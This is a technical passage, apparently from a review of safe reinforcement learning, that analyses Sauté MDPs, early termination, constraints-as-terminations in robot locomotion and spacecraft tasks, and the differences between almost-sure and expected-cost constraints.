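By the theorem, a policy that is optimal for one of the three problems is optimal for all of them, because they assign values to policies in the same way. For a policy within the budget, the minimum over $\lambda$ is reached at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the ordinary reward. For a policy over the budget, a larger $\lambda$ always lowers the value, so the minimum is $-\infty$. The third problem gives the same two results directly. As with early termination, the argument holds only if at least one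 policy stays within the budget. Otherwise every policy has the value $-\infty$ and counts as optimal in the last two problems.

Theorem 2 covers random transitions, under three assumptions. In reward form, they are:

- A1: the reward $\tilde r_n$ is bounded, measurable and never positive, and wherever it jumps it takes the higher value (upper semi-continuity).
- A2: the set of actions is compact, which for actions described by a few numbers means closed and bounded.
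- A3: the transitions are weakly continuous, so a small change in $(s,z,a)$ causes only a small change in the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state.

The theorem has two parts. First, for any finite $n$ there is an optimal value function that satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V_n^*(s,z) = \max_{a} \Big( \tilde r_n(s,z,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',z'}\big[V_n^*(s',z')\big] \Big),$$

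and an optimal policy of the form $\pi_n^*(a \mid s,z)$. This is what justifies using ordinary algorithms. Second, as $n$ grows, the values $V_n^*$ fall steadily towards $V_\infty^*$, the optimal value under the infinite penalty.

Sootla and colleagues call the assumptions mild, but A1 and A3 do not always hold. The reward jumps at $z = 0$, where its value is $r(s,a)$, so A1 holds only if $-n$ is no higher than any ordinary reward. A3 applies to the safety state as well as the ordinary one, and the next safety state depends on the safety cost. If that cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, the next safety state jumps too, and A3 fails. The robot in the crossing-routes cartoon has this kind of cost. The pendulum swing-up task avoids the problem because its cost falls gradually to zero at the edge of the unsafe range. Tasks with finitely many states and actions also avoid it if the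 safety state takes only finitely many values. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work where they fail, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Theorem 3 connects the infinite penalty to the almost-sure constraint. The constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s,z)} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{s.t.} \quad z_t \ge 0 \;\text{ almost surely, for all } t \ge 0.$$

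If an optimal policy for $\widetilde{\mathcal M}_\infty$ has a finite value, it is also optimal for this problem. Any positive probability of overspending would make the expected return $-\infty$, so a policy with a finite value overspends with probability zero. The two problems have the same objective among such policies, so they have the same best policy.

The theorems leave a gap between the problem whose solution is safe and the problem that an algorithm can solve. Theorem 3 requires an infinite penalty, while the Bellman equation in Theorem 2 requires a finite one. Sootla and colleagues note in their appendix that the equation may fail in the limit without further assumptions. The second part of Theorem 2 narrows the gap for the values but not for the policies. With a finite $n$, an agent may still accept a small chance of the penalty in return for a large reward. Sootla and colleagues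 acknowledge that in some settings the best policy for a large $n$ may not approximate the almost-surely safe one well.

### A wrapper around the environment

The Sauté wrapper is a layer of code between the learning algorithm and the environment. The algorithm needs only what Sootla and colleagues call cosmetic changes. For environments in the widely used OpenAI Gym format, the wrapper replaces the reset and step functions. The reset function starts an episode and returns the first observation, and the step function carries out an action and returns the next observation and the reward.

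The new reset function appends a full budget to the first observation. The new step function runs the original one, subtracts the step's safety cost from the safety state, reshapes the reward and appends the new safety state to the observation. Sootla and colleagues also divide by the budget, so that every episode starts from the same value:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t/d}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = 1.$$

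They write that the normalised value always lies between zero and one. This is true at $\gamma_l = 1$ as long as the agent stays within budget, but the value is negative after overspending and can exceed 1 if $\gamma_l$ is less than 1. The formula also does not allow a budget of exactly zero, which the binary tasks of the early-terminated MDP use.

A five-step episode shows how the wrapper works and where the formula and the code differ. The budget is 3, the ordinary reward is 2 per step, and the penalty is $n = 10$, with no discounting. The safety state is unnormalised to keep the numbers simple.

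| Step | Safety cost | $z$ before | $z$ after | Reward by the formula | Reward by the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −10 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −10 | −10 |

The agent overspends at step 4. The formula $\tilde r_n(s_t,z_t,a_t)$ uses the safety state from before the action, so the penalty starts at step 5 and the return is −2. In the code, the penalty starts at step 4 and the return is −14. The listing in *Sauté RL* and OmniSafe (2023), a software library with its own version of Sauté, both update the safety state before using it to choose between the ordinary reward and the penalty.

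In the theory, episodes never end, so a delay of one step only reduces the penalty slightly. In a finite episode, the formula has the same timing problem as the early-terminated MDP. If the agent in the example overspent at step 5 instead, the formula would give it the full return of 10, and the code would give −2. The task remains Markov either way, because the current state, safety state and action determine the updated safety state.

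OmniSafe also differs from the paper by giving the ordinary reward only if the safety state is strictly above zero, whereas the paper counts zero as safe too. With whole-number costs and $\gamma_l = 1$, an agent with a budget of 3 could then incur a total cost of only 2 without a penalty.

The library also converts the budget to a discounted one, as if the agent spread its costs evenly over an episode of $T$ steps:

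$$d' = \frac{d}{T} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma_l^T}{1-\gamma_l}.$$

This fails at $\gamma_l = 1$, the value Sootla and colleagues used, because the denominator is then zero. Below 1, it can allow far more harm than the user intended. For example, at $\gamma_l = 0.99$, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted budget of about 2.5. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at each of its first three steps exceeds this, but one that incurs a cost of 1 at each of the last 500 steps uses only about 0.65, even though its total cost is 20 times the original budget.

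### One policy for many budgets

In a Sauté MDP, the budget is only the starting value of the safety state, so a user can change it after training by starting the episode from a different value. Most constrained methods fix the budget as part of the problem and must be trained again for a new one.

This works partly because an agent that has spent 20 of its 60 units is in the same position as one that started from its current state with 40 (if the time left is also the same or doesn't matter). Training with a budget of 60 therefore gives the agent some experience with 40 units left, though mostly in the middle of episodes. With $\gamma_l = 1$, the safety state never rises above 60, so the policy has to extrapolate to a budget of 80.

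Drawing the starting budget at random fills these gaps. Sootla and colleagues drew it uniformly between 5 and 100 at the start of each training episode, and the resulting policy kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only on 60. Normalising the remaining budget by a fixed amount, such as the largest budget, lets the agent distinguish a small budget from a large one. If the wrapper divided by each episode's own budget, every episode would start at 1. Simmer instead raises the starting budget gradually during training.

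### What the extra state costs

Sootla and colleagues list several limits of their method. They treat only one constraint, and expect that adding more would complicate reshaping the reward. Each constraint would also add a number to the state, which makes the value function and the policy harder to learn. For this reason, they think a Lagrangian method can need less data. They also leave the problem of constraint violations during training to other methods.

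Adding the safety state enlarges the state space. In a task with 100 ordinary states, costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 25, the safety state can take 26 values within the budget. If all overspent values count as one more, the agent faces 2,700 combinations instead of 100.

Learning about 2,700 combinations needn't take 27 times as much data, because the designer already knows how the safety state changes. Sootla and colleagues suggested using this knowledge, and Yu and colleagues later did so in tasks with finitely many states and no episodes. Their algorithm estimates only the original transition probabilities and calculates the rest. They prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps $T$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs a lot of computation, because its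 safety state has about $4T^{3/2}$ possible values, or 4 million for a run of 10,000 steps. Their result is also for a different constraint, on the long-run average, and they replace the infinite penalty with a bounded one.

### What earlier methods added to the state

Adding a constraint to the state is an older idea than Sauté. Sootla and colleagues trace it to Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), *Nonlinear Control Synthesis under Double Constraints*, a paper in classical control theory. By their account, it concerns a system with a known model and unknown disturbances, in which the controller has a limited amount of energy for the whole run. The added state $k$ is the energy left. It falls at a rate equal to the weighted squared size of the control signal $u$,

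$$\dot k = -\lVert u(t)\rVert^2_{R(t)},$$

and the limit on total energy becomes the condition that $k \ge 0$ at the end. This is the safety state in continuous time. Sauté applies it to tasks with random transitions and an unknown model.

A second line of work came from the study of risk. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, added the accumulated cost to the state. According to Sootla and colleagues, the paper showed that the best policy for minimising CVaR, the mean cost of the worst episodes, must depend on this total as well as on the current state. The paper treated CVaR as the objective and, according to Sootla and colleagues, did not establish the form of the best policy when CVaR is a constraint.

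Chow and colleagues used the idea for CVaR constraints. Their added state $x$ follows the same update as the safety state, $x_{t+1} = (x_t - l_t)/\gamma_l$, but it starts from $\nu$ and not from the budget $d$. This $\nu$ is the threshold in the CVaR formula, and the algorithm has to learn it together with the policy and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The penalty comes once, at the end of the episode, and grows with the amount by which the cost exceeded the threshold:

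$$-\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,(-x_T)^+ .$$

Sootla and colleagues see the different starting value as the main practical advantage of their method, because a user of Sauté can set it directly to any budget, whereas the right $\nu$ has to be learned.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds the Lagrange multipliers to the state. It starts with a task in which an agent moves between a base and two sites. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. The agent can solve the task by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability.

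A fixed weighting of the rewards can't reliably produce this policy. If one site has a higher weight than the other, the agent never visits the site with the lower weight. If the two sites have equal weights below the base's, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the sites. If their equal weights are above the base's, the agent gains most by never returning to base. The right policy is optimal only when all three weights are equal, but then every other policy is optimal too.

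Their solution is to keep changing the weights while the agent acts, and to let the policy observe them. Time is divided into blocks of $T_0$ steps. After each block, the multiplier for requirement $i$ changes by

$$\lambda_{i,k+1} = \Big[\lambda_{i,k} - \frac{\eta_\lambda}{T_0} \sum_{t \in \text{block } k} \big(r_i(s_t,a_t) - c_i\big)\Big]^+,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 when the agent is at site $i$, $c_i$ is the required share of time and $\eta_\lambda$ is a step size. If the agent neglects a site, that site's multiplier rises until the policy sends the agent there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent then meets every requirement with probability one and comes within $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$ of the best average reward, where $B$ bounds the size of $r_i - c_i$. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements with room to spare, and that each block gives an unbiased estimate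 of the policy's average performance. The updates have to continue after training, because no single policy along the way needs to be close to optimal.

The multiplier is a scaled running total of shortfalls, with a floor at zero. It is therefore closer to the accumulated cost than Sootla and colleagues suggest when they object that it measures risk indirectly and that the agent could observe the cost directly. The larger difference is that the multiplier method's "with probability one" guarantee applies to the average over an endless run. Any finite stretch can fall far short, so the guarantee does not protect an individual episode with a fixed budget.

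### Tracking something other than the exact budget

Later methods use the augmented state for other kinds of constraint. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises the reward on a violation, with versions for expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints. One claimed advantage is that exact costs in the state help the learner work out which actions caused a violation.

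The exact remaining budget may be the wrong quantity to track for an expected-cost constraint. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) train agents on recorded data and allow an action only if the lowest expected future cost after it, $Q_C^*(s,a)$, fits within the remaining budget $\delta$. Updating the budget exactly works in deterministic tasks, but in tasks with random transitions, an unlucky one can leave the agent in a state where no action fits the budget.

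Suppose the budget is 1 and an action leads, with equal probability, to a state where a further cost of 2 is unavoidable or to a state with no further cost. The expected cost is 1, so the action is allowed. But the exact budget is still 1 in the unlucky state, where the agent needs 2. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace it with a "soft" budget,

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

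where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected future cost from the next state. Without discounting, the agent in the example receives a budget of 2 in the unlucky state and 0 in the lucky one. They prove that every policy restricted in this way meets the expected-cost limit, provided that some policy can meet it at all. The average cost in the example is 1, as required, but half of the episodes cost 2. Under an almost-sure budget of 1, the agent would have to avoid the action altogether.

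## Ending the episode with a probability that grows with the violation

Early termination and the Sauté MDP treat an agent that goes slightly over budget the same as one that goes far over. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) argue in *CaT* that ending the episode at any violation can make the agent too cautious to explore, and that it prevents the agent from learning how to recover, because every action in an unsafe state leads to the same result. Their alternative, constraints as terminations (CaT), ends the episode with a probability that rises with the size of the violation, so an agent in an unsafe state can learn which actions reduce the violation.

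### The termination probability

CaT has no budget for a whole episode. Each constraint applies to single steps and has a function $c_i(s,a)$ that is positive when the agent violates it. For a motor, $c_i$ could be the torque (turning force) minus the allowed torque. The stated aim is to keep the share of steps with a violation small, with later steps counting for less. The termination probability at step $t$ is

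$$\delta_t = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\, \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation, or zero if there is none, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability that constraint $i$ can cause. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation in each batch of experience:

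$$c_i^{\max} \leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max} + (1-\tau) \max_{\text{batch}} c_i^+ ,$$

where $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it changes. Chane-Sane and colleagues found training slightly less stable when they used only the latest batch.

Suppose a motor has a limit of 3 newton-metres (Nm) and the robot applies 4 Nm, a violation of 1 Nm. If the running maximum violation is 5 Nm and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, the termination probability is 5%. Later in training, when the running maximum has fallen to 2 Nm, the same violation gives 12.5%. The signal therefore stays strong as violations shrink, and the designer doesn't have to put forces, speeds and angles on a common scale. If a second constraint gives 8% at the same step, the overall probability is the higher of the two, not their sum.

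Chane-Sane and colleagues divide the constraints into two groups. Hard constraints have $p_i^{\max} = 1$ and cover things the robot should never do, such as hitting the ground with its knees or body. For soft constraints, $p_i^{\max}$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first and faces stricter enforcement later. Even for a hard constraint, the probability of ending the episode depends on the size of the violation, and is 50% when the violation is half as large as the running maximum.

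### What a violation costs the agent

The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Big(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\Big)\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The product combines the usual discount with the probability that the episode is still running. Small termination probabilities have a large effect if they recur. With a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value without termination is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. With a 10% chance of termination at each step, and the current reward kept, it is

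$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 9.2.$$

At a termination probability of 5% the value is about 17, and at 1% it is about 50. An agent that halves its violation, and so cuts the probability from 10% to 5%, nearly doubles its return. If any violation ended the episode, its return would be 1 in both cases. The published algorithm also multiplies the current reward by $1-\delta_t$, which lowers the value at 10% from 9.2 to 8.3. Termination deters violations only if rewards are positive, because an agent that expects negative rewards gains by ending the episode.

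"Termination" here means only that future reward ends. The simulator doesn't reset the robot, which carries on from the unsafe state and gathers experience of recovering from it. Nor does the algorithm decide at random whether to end the episode. It uses the probability directly as a fraction, so the estimated worth of a step becomes

$$(1-\delta_t)\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big).$$

This takes two small changes to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm in robotics. One multiplies each reward by $1-\delta_t$, and the other replaces the yes-or-no marker for the end of an episode with $\delta_t$.

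### Walking and climbing with Solo-12

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested CaT on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with twelve motors that should not exceed 3 Nm. They trained it in simulation to follow commands for speed and direction, with more than 60 constraint terms. Some of these protected the robot, while others shaped its walking style. On flat ground, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

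| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with all constraints hard | 0 | – |

N-P3O is their own version of an earlier constrained form of PPO. It struggled to learn until they turned two of its constraints into rewards.

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that termination at any violation failed because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so $\delta_t$ is always 1, every step is worth zero, and the robot has nothing to learn from. Their test was harsher than Sun and colleagues' experiments, which had a single safety cost, used a recurrent network and let the agent keep the reward it had already earned. The result shows that an all-or-nothing rule fails with dozens of constraints, but it doesn't show that the rule fails when there is only one.

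The researchers then tested the trained policies on the real robot, using motion-capture cameras to locate it on a known course. It had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope, and climb a platform about as high as its body. CaT succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Most failures were on the sideways stairs, which the robot often would not climb. In another version, they made following the commanded speed a constraint instead of a reward. Overall success rose to 90.6%, and success on the sideways stairs doubled from 42.5% to 85%, but time over the torque limit rose to 1.7%.

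The style constraints applied only on flat ground. Enforcing them everywhere lowered the success rate to 34.4%, partly because a robot can't climb a platform while keeping its body level.

In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) taught the same robot to climb, leap and crawl using a depth camera. Simulating camera images is slow, so they trained in two stages. First, they used PPO and CaT to train a policy that received the exact shape of the terrain from the simulator. They then recorded 2 million steps of its behaviour and combined them with new experience to train a second policy that received only what the camera would see.

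The second stage used an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from stored experience. CaT's scale $c_i^{\max}$ keeps changing, so old termination probabilities go out of date. The researchers instead stored the size of each violation and recalculated the probability whenever they reused a step. They also took the square root of each violation so that extreme values would matter less. A violation 1% as large as the running maximum then counts as 10% of it.

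In simulation, the camera policy did about as well as the first-stage policy on three of the four courses and slightly worse on the leaps. It also beat three methods that trained a camera policy to imitate the first-stage policy or to reconstruct the terrain. On most levels it exceeded the torque limit less than 4% of the time and the body-tilt limit less than 10% of the time. These figures cover only successful runs, excluding falls and robots stuck against an obstacle, so the figures for all runs could be higher. Without CaT in the second stage, the robot got further along the courses but broke the limits much more often.

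On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 85% of attempts at climbing a step, 70% at leaping a gap and 100% at crawling, with 20 attempts at each. The robot could climb a 40 cm step, about one and a half times its own height. But it seems to have drawn more current than its batteries could supply, which probably damaged them during the study. CaT can only discourage violations of constraints that the designer specifies, and neither the constraints nor the simulation included a battery limit.

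### A robot with an arm on a simulated Moon

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) examined what the termination probability can and cannot enforce. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to walk towards a target and place its hand at a given position and angle. Gravity was one sixth of Earth's, and the terrain included rough ground, hills and craters. The soft constraints followed the 5% to 25% schedule and reached 25% when training was 60% complete.

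On easy terrain, the hand ended up 3.2 cm and 6.8 degrees from its target on average. To find out what the constraints contributed, the researchers trained a second policy with only the hard ones. They ran each policy on 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds and measured how much of the time each soft constraint was violated:

| Soft constraint | With all constraints | With hard constraints only |
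|---|---|---|
| Hip and thigh torque | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Walking speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Distance of joints from default pose | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Stumbling | 0% | 3.42% |
| Slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The full policy never violated a hard constraint in 5,000 independent episodes. The simulation was set to continue after a violation, so early termination doesn't explain this result. With 95% confidence, the true violation rate is below about 0.06% per episode for this one policy on this easy terrain.

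The walking-speed violations come partly from the task. The limit is 0.25 metres per second and targets can be 2.5 metres ahead, so the robot has to walk at the limit for almost the whole ten-second episode to reach the farthest ones. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore describe soft constraints as strong preferences, not guarantees. The best policy breaks a limit slightly if doing so gains more reward than it loses on average through the added risk of termination.

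They also point out that only the worst violation counts at each step, because the formula takes the maximum over all constraints. Suppose the knee torque gives a termination probability of 20% and a slipping foot gives 10%. The episode then has a 20% chance of ending at that step, and stopping the slip alone would not lower it. This doesn't seem to have done much harm in their experiments. When they removed the constraint on joint positions, the robot violated it 52.91% of the time, up from 6.45%, while most other violation rates barely changed.

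### Two ways in which CaT can fail

The running maximum causes problems when the size of violations differs greatly between phases of a task. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it and stop its rotation. A constraint has one scale for the whole task, so after large violations in one phase, small violations in another barely raise the termination probability. If the running maximum is 100, a violation of 1 in the phase that needs precision gives a termination probability of only 0.25% for a soft constraint. The researchers therefore split such a constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies near contact, each with its own scale.

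The other failure occurs when the goal lies in a region where violations are likely. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, trained a simulated CubeSat (a small, box-shaped satellite) to dock. It had to move slower than 0.05 metres per second when within half a metre of the goal. With CaT, it stayed just outside that distance, entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task.

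The earlier arithmetic explains why. A satellite that receives a reward of 1 per step outside the corridor has a value of 100. If being inside carries a 30% chance of termination at each step, the same reward there gives a value of only 2.3, so the reward per step inside would have to be about 44 times as large. Arora and colleagues derive the same factor and call the problem feasibility collapse. A slow enough approach would not violate the speed limit, so hovering is more a failure of learning than a sensible solution. Arora and colleagues added a second value estimate, which predicts how long the satellite will stay correctly docked and ignores the termination probability. The satellite then completed 79.4% of dockings, while its average compliance with the constraints fell from 97.1% to 94.5%.

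### An observer whose standards the agent must infer

In CaT, the designer writes down the constraints, and the termination probability depends only on the current step. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) had already studied a case where the designer doesn't write down the constraints and the probability also depends on earlier steps. Someone outside the task, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, becomes less and less comfortable and may eventually stop the agent. The agent isn't told what the passenger dislikes and only finds out when the episode ends.

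In their model, each action has a hidden cost $c_t(s_t,a_t)$. At step $h$, the observer ends the episode with probability

$$\rho\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t(s_t,a_t) - \theta\Big), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the total cost at which the chance reaches 50%. With $\theta = 5$, the observer ends the episode with a probability of 0.7% per step if the agent has incurred no cost, 12% at a total of 3 and 88% at a total of 7. After termination, the agent earns nothing more. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes, which a safety budget doesn't allow.

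Termination is final in this model, but *"Trust me on this"* (2025) considers a variant in which a human takes over from the agent for a fixed number of steps, at a cost.

If the agent knew the costs, it would need to remember only their running total, much as a Sauté agent observes its remaining budget. Because the agent doesn't know them, Tennenholtz and colleagues' algorithm estimates the costs that best explain when episodes ended and when they continued. Every step is informative, since a step at which the observer does nothing is evidence that the total is still low. They prove that, with high probability, the error in an action's estimated cost stays within a bound inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in the same state and at the same step.

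The algorithm then plans as if the uncertain costs were at the low end of their plausible range and the uncertain rewards at the high end, which encourages the agent to try things it knows little about. After $K$ episodes of at most $H$ steps, its regret is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\kappa\, |\mathcal{S}|^2 |\mathcal{A}|^2 H^{8.5} L^3 K}.$$

Here $L$ bounds the overall size of the costs. The factor $\kappa$ is large when termination is almost certain or almost impossible, because a little extra cost then hardly changes the probability of termination, so it is hard to detect. The average loss per episode tends to zero as $K$ grows, but the bound has little practical use. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can't lose more than 100 in a 100-step episode. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound would exceed that maximum for roughly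 the first ten trillion episodes.

TermPG, a practical version for larger problems, trains three neural networks to predict the hidden costs and adds the lowest predicted total to the state. It also uses the predicted chance of survival as the discount factor, so future rewards count for less as termination becomes more likely. CaT later used its termination probability in a similar way, but TermPG has to learn the probability from experience.

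Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in Backseat Driver, a driving game on an endless five-lane road. The agent earned reward for overtaking cars, while a simulated passenger disliked it when the car collected coins. The agent could see the coins but had to learn from the terminations to avoid them. Over five training runs, TermPG earned an average reward of 8.7. A standard policy-gradient algorithm, which ignored termination, earned 5.3, and the same algorithm with a fixed penalty for being stopped earned 5.9. A recurrent version, which could in principle have inferred the costs from its memory of the episode, earned 3.4. TermPG therefore earned about 47% more than the best alternative, although Tennenholtz and colleagues write that it earned twice as much.

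In a second experiment, five people watched recorded driving and stopped it whenever they felt "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a model on the resulting 512 terminations and used it as the passenger. TermPG earned a reward of 8.3, against 7.4 for the standard algorithm with a fixed penalty, a gap smaller than the spread between training runs. Also subtracting the predicted costs from the reward raised TermPG's result to 11.8, but the same change lowered it from 8.7 to 6.0 in the coin experiment. Without the survival-based discount, TermPG's reward fell to 6.9 with coins and 5.9 with the human model. No person stopped the agent during training, so the experiment doesn't test how people would respond as the agent's driving changed.

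## Which notion of safety each formulation enforces

Early termination and the Sauté penalty both depend on the total cost of a single episode, so a low-cost episode can't offset one that exceeds the budget. Both methods therefore aim to enforce the almost-sure constraint, which limits the cost of each episode with probability one, whereas the standard constrained MDP limits the average cost over episodes. An optimal policy for the rewritten task may not be optimal for a problem originally stated with the average constraint.

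### An average budget under a per-episode rule

Sun and colleagues define their constrained MDP with a limit on expected cost, but their proof uses the set of policies whose total cost in a single run stays within the budget. The two constraints are equivalent if the task, the starting state and the policy are all deterministic.

An expected budget and an almost-sure budget can disagree whenever anything is random, even if only the policy is. Suppose the short route always incurs a cost of 1 and gives a reward of 10, while the long route has no cost and gives a reward of 8. With an expected budget of 0.5, the best policy takes the short route half the time, for an average reward of 9. With an almost-sure budget of 0.5, the agent must always take the long route. Early termination can't reproduce the 50% policy, because an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. The agent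 prefers the short route if $r_e$ is above −2 and the long route if it is below. At exactly −2 the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to choose the 50% mix over any other.

A random starting position can have the same effect. In Sootla and colleagues' double pendulum experiment, safety varied with the starting position even though the pendulum moves deterministically.

The mismatch is clearest in PointGather, where an agent collects apples among bombs on a budget of 0.1 bombs per game. An average of 0.1 allows one bomb in 10% of games, or two bombs in 5% of them, but a limit of 0.1 on every game allows none, because the agent can only hit whole bombs. Ending the game when the total exceeds 0.1 is therefore the same as ending it at the first bomb. Sun and colleagues describe the zero-budget rule as a tightened approximation, but in PointGather the tightening comes from applying an average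 budget to every game, and setting the budget to zero doesn't tighten it further.

A designer who wants at most one bomb in every ten games could treat ten games as one episode with a budget of 1. The agent would carry its remaining budget from game to game, so taking a risk in the first game would mean giving up that option in the other nine. This is stricter than a limit on the average, which would also allow two bombs in one set of ten games and none in the next.

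### The Sauté penalty as a termination reward

In a task with discounted rewards and no time limit, the two formulations are nearly the same, even though one stops the episode and the other lets it continue.

Suppose the safety state $z$ is negative. Safety costs are never negative and $\gamma_l$ is at most 1, so

$$z' = \frac{z-l}{\gamma_l} \le z < 0.$$

The safety state stays negative whatever the agent does, and the agent receives $-n$ at every step from then on. The value of this stream is

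$$-n - \gamma n - \gamma^2 n - \dots = -\frac{n}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every overspent state has the value $-n/(1-\gamma)$, and all actions in it are equally good. Merging these states into one terminal state with a single reward of that amount therefore leaves the values of all other states unchanged. The result is an early-terminated MDP whose state includes the remaining budget.

The exact termination reward depends on when the penalty starts. Under the Sauté formula, the agent keeps its ordinary reward for the step that overspends, and the penalties begin one step later. This matches Sun and colleagues' algorithm, which adds $r_e$ to that step's reward, if

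$$r_e = -\frac{\gamma\, n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The Sauté code replaces the reward of the overspending step itself with a penalty of $-n/(1-\gamma)$. With $n = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the code gives a termination reward of −1,000, while the formula gives −990.

This derivation doesn't require the task to be deterministic. Theorem 3, which connects an infinite Sauté penalty to the almost-sure constraint, therefore also applies to early termination in random tasks, which Proposition 1 doesn't cover. For the theorem to apply, the early-terminated task must include the running total in its state, the termination reward must be infinitely negative, and some policy must have a finite value.

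With a time limit, the match fails. If episodes have $H$ steps and the penalty starts at step $h$, the remaining penalties are worth

$$-n\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H-h+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

at that step, or $-n(H-h+1)$ without discounting. In a 100-step episode with $n = 10$ and no discounting, an agent that overspends at step 10 pays 910, while one that overspends at step 98 pays 30. Suppose the ordinary reward is 2 per step and the agent can take a prize worth 50, after which it can't avoid overspending at the next step. At step 97, taking the prize costs it 30 in penalties and 6 in lost rewards, so it comes out ahead. At step 9, the same choice would cost it 1,092. A single termination reward of −500 would deter the agent in both cases. (Some learning algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of what later steps would have been worth. With these, a late violation again costs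 about $n/(1-\gamma)$.)

Two practical differences remain even without a time limit. A Sauté policy observes the remaining budget, whereas Sun and colleagues restrict the policy to the original state and mostly train with a budget of zero. The agents also collect different data, because after exceeding the budget a Sauté agent keeps acting in states where every action earns the same reward, while an agent under early termination starts a new episode. The agent can't learn from these extra steps which action is better, but they can help an algorithm that learns a model of the environment's dynamics. Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté with two such algorithms and with model-free ones.

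### The same added state with a different reward

The added state does not by itself make a method almost surely safe. Yu and colleagues use nearly the same state as Sauté to enforce an average. Their state $z$ has the opposite sign, so it rises with violations and falls when the agent does better than the constraint requires. They reshape the reward to

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the next value of $z$ and $\Phi$ is a Huber potential, a function that is zero up to $z = 0$, then curves upwards, and from a point $W$ onwards rises in a straight line with slope $\Lambda$.

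Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs because each $\Phi(z')$ reappears at the next step with the opposite sign, leaving the ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation. An agent that exceeds the limit early and makes up for it later incurs no net penalty, as an average constraint requires. Each further unit of violation adds at most $\Lambda$ to the penalty, whereas a Sauté agent receives the full penalty for even the smallest violation. The reward therefore determines which constraint the agent aims to meet, and the added state gives it the information it needs to do so.

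Constraints as terminations fits neither constraint. It has no budget for the episode. It is meant to keep violations rare, which is a kind of average, but the designer never sets a limit on how often they may occur. The designer chooses the termination probabilities and learns only after training how often the agent breaks each constraint.

### When no policy is safe with probability one

Theorem 3 applies only if some policy stays within the budget with probability one. A task with random transitions may have no such policy. Sootla and colleagues give transitions with Gaussian noise as an example that satisfies the continuity assumption of Theorem 2. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so if it acts directly on a robot's position, a single step can, with small probability, move the robot any distance.

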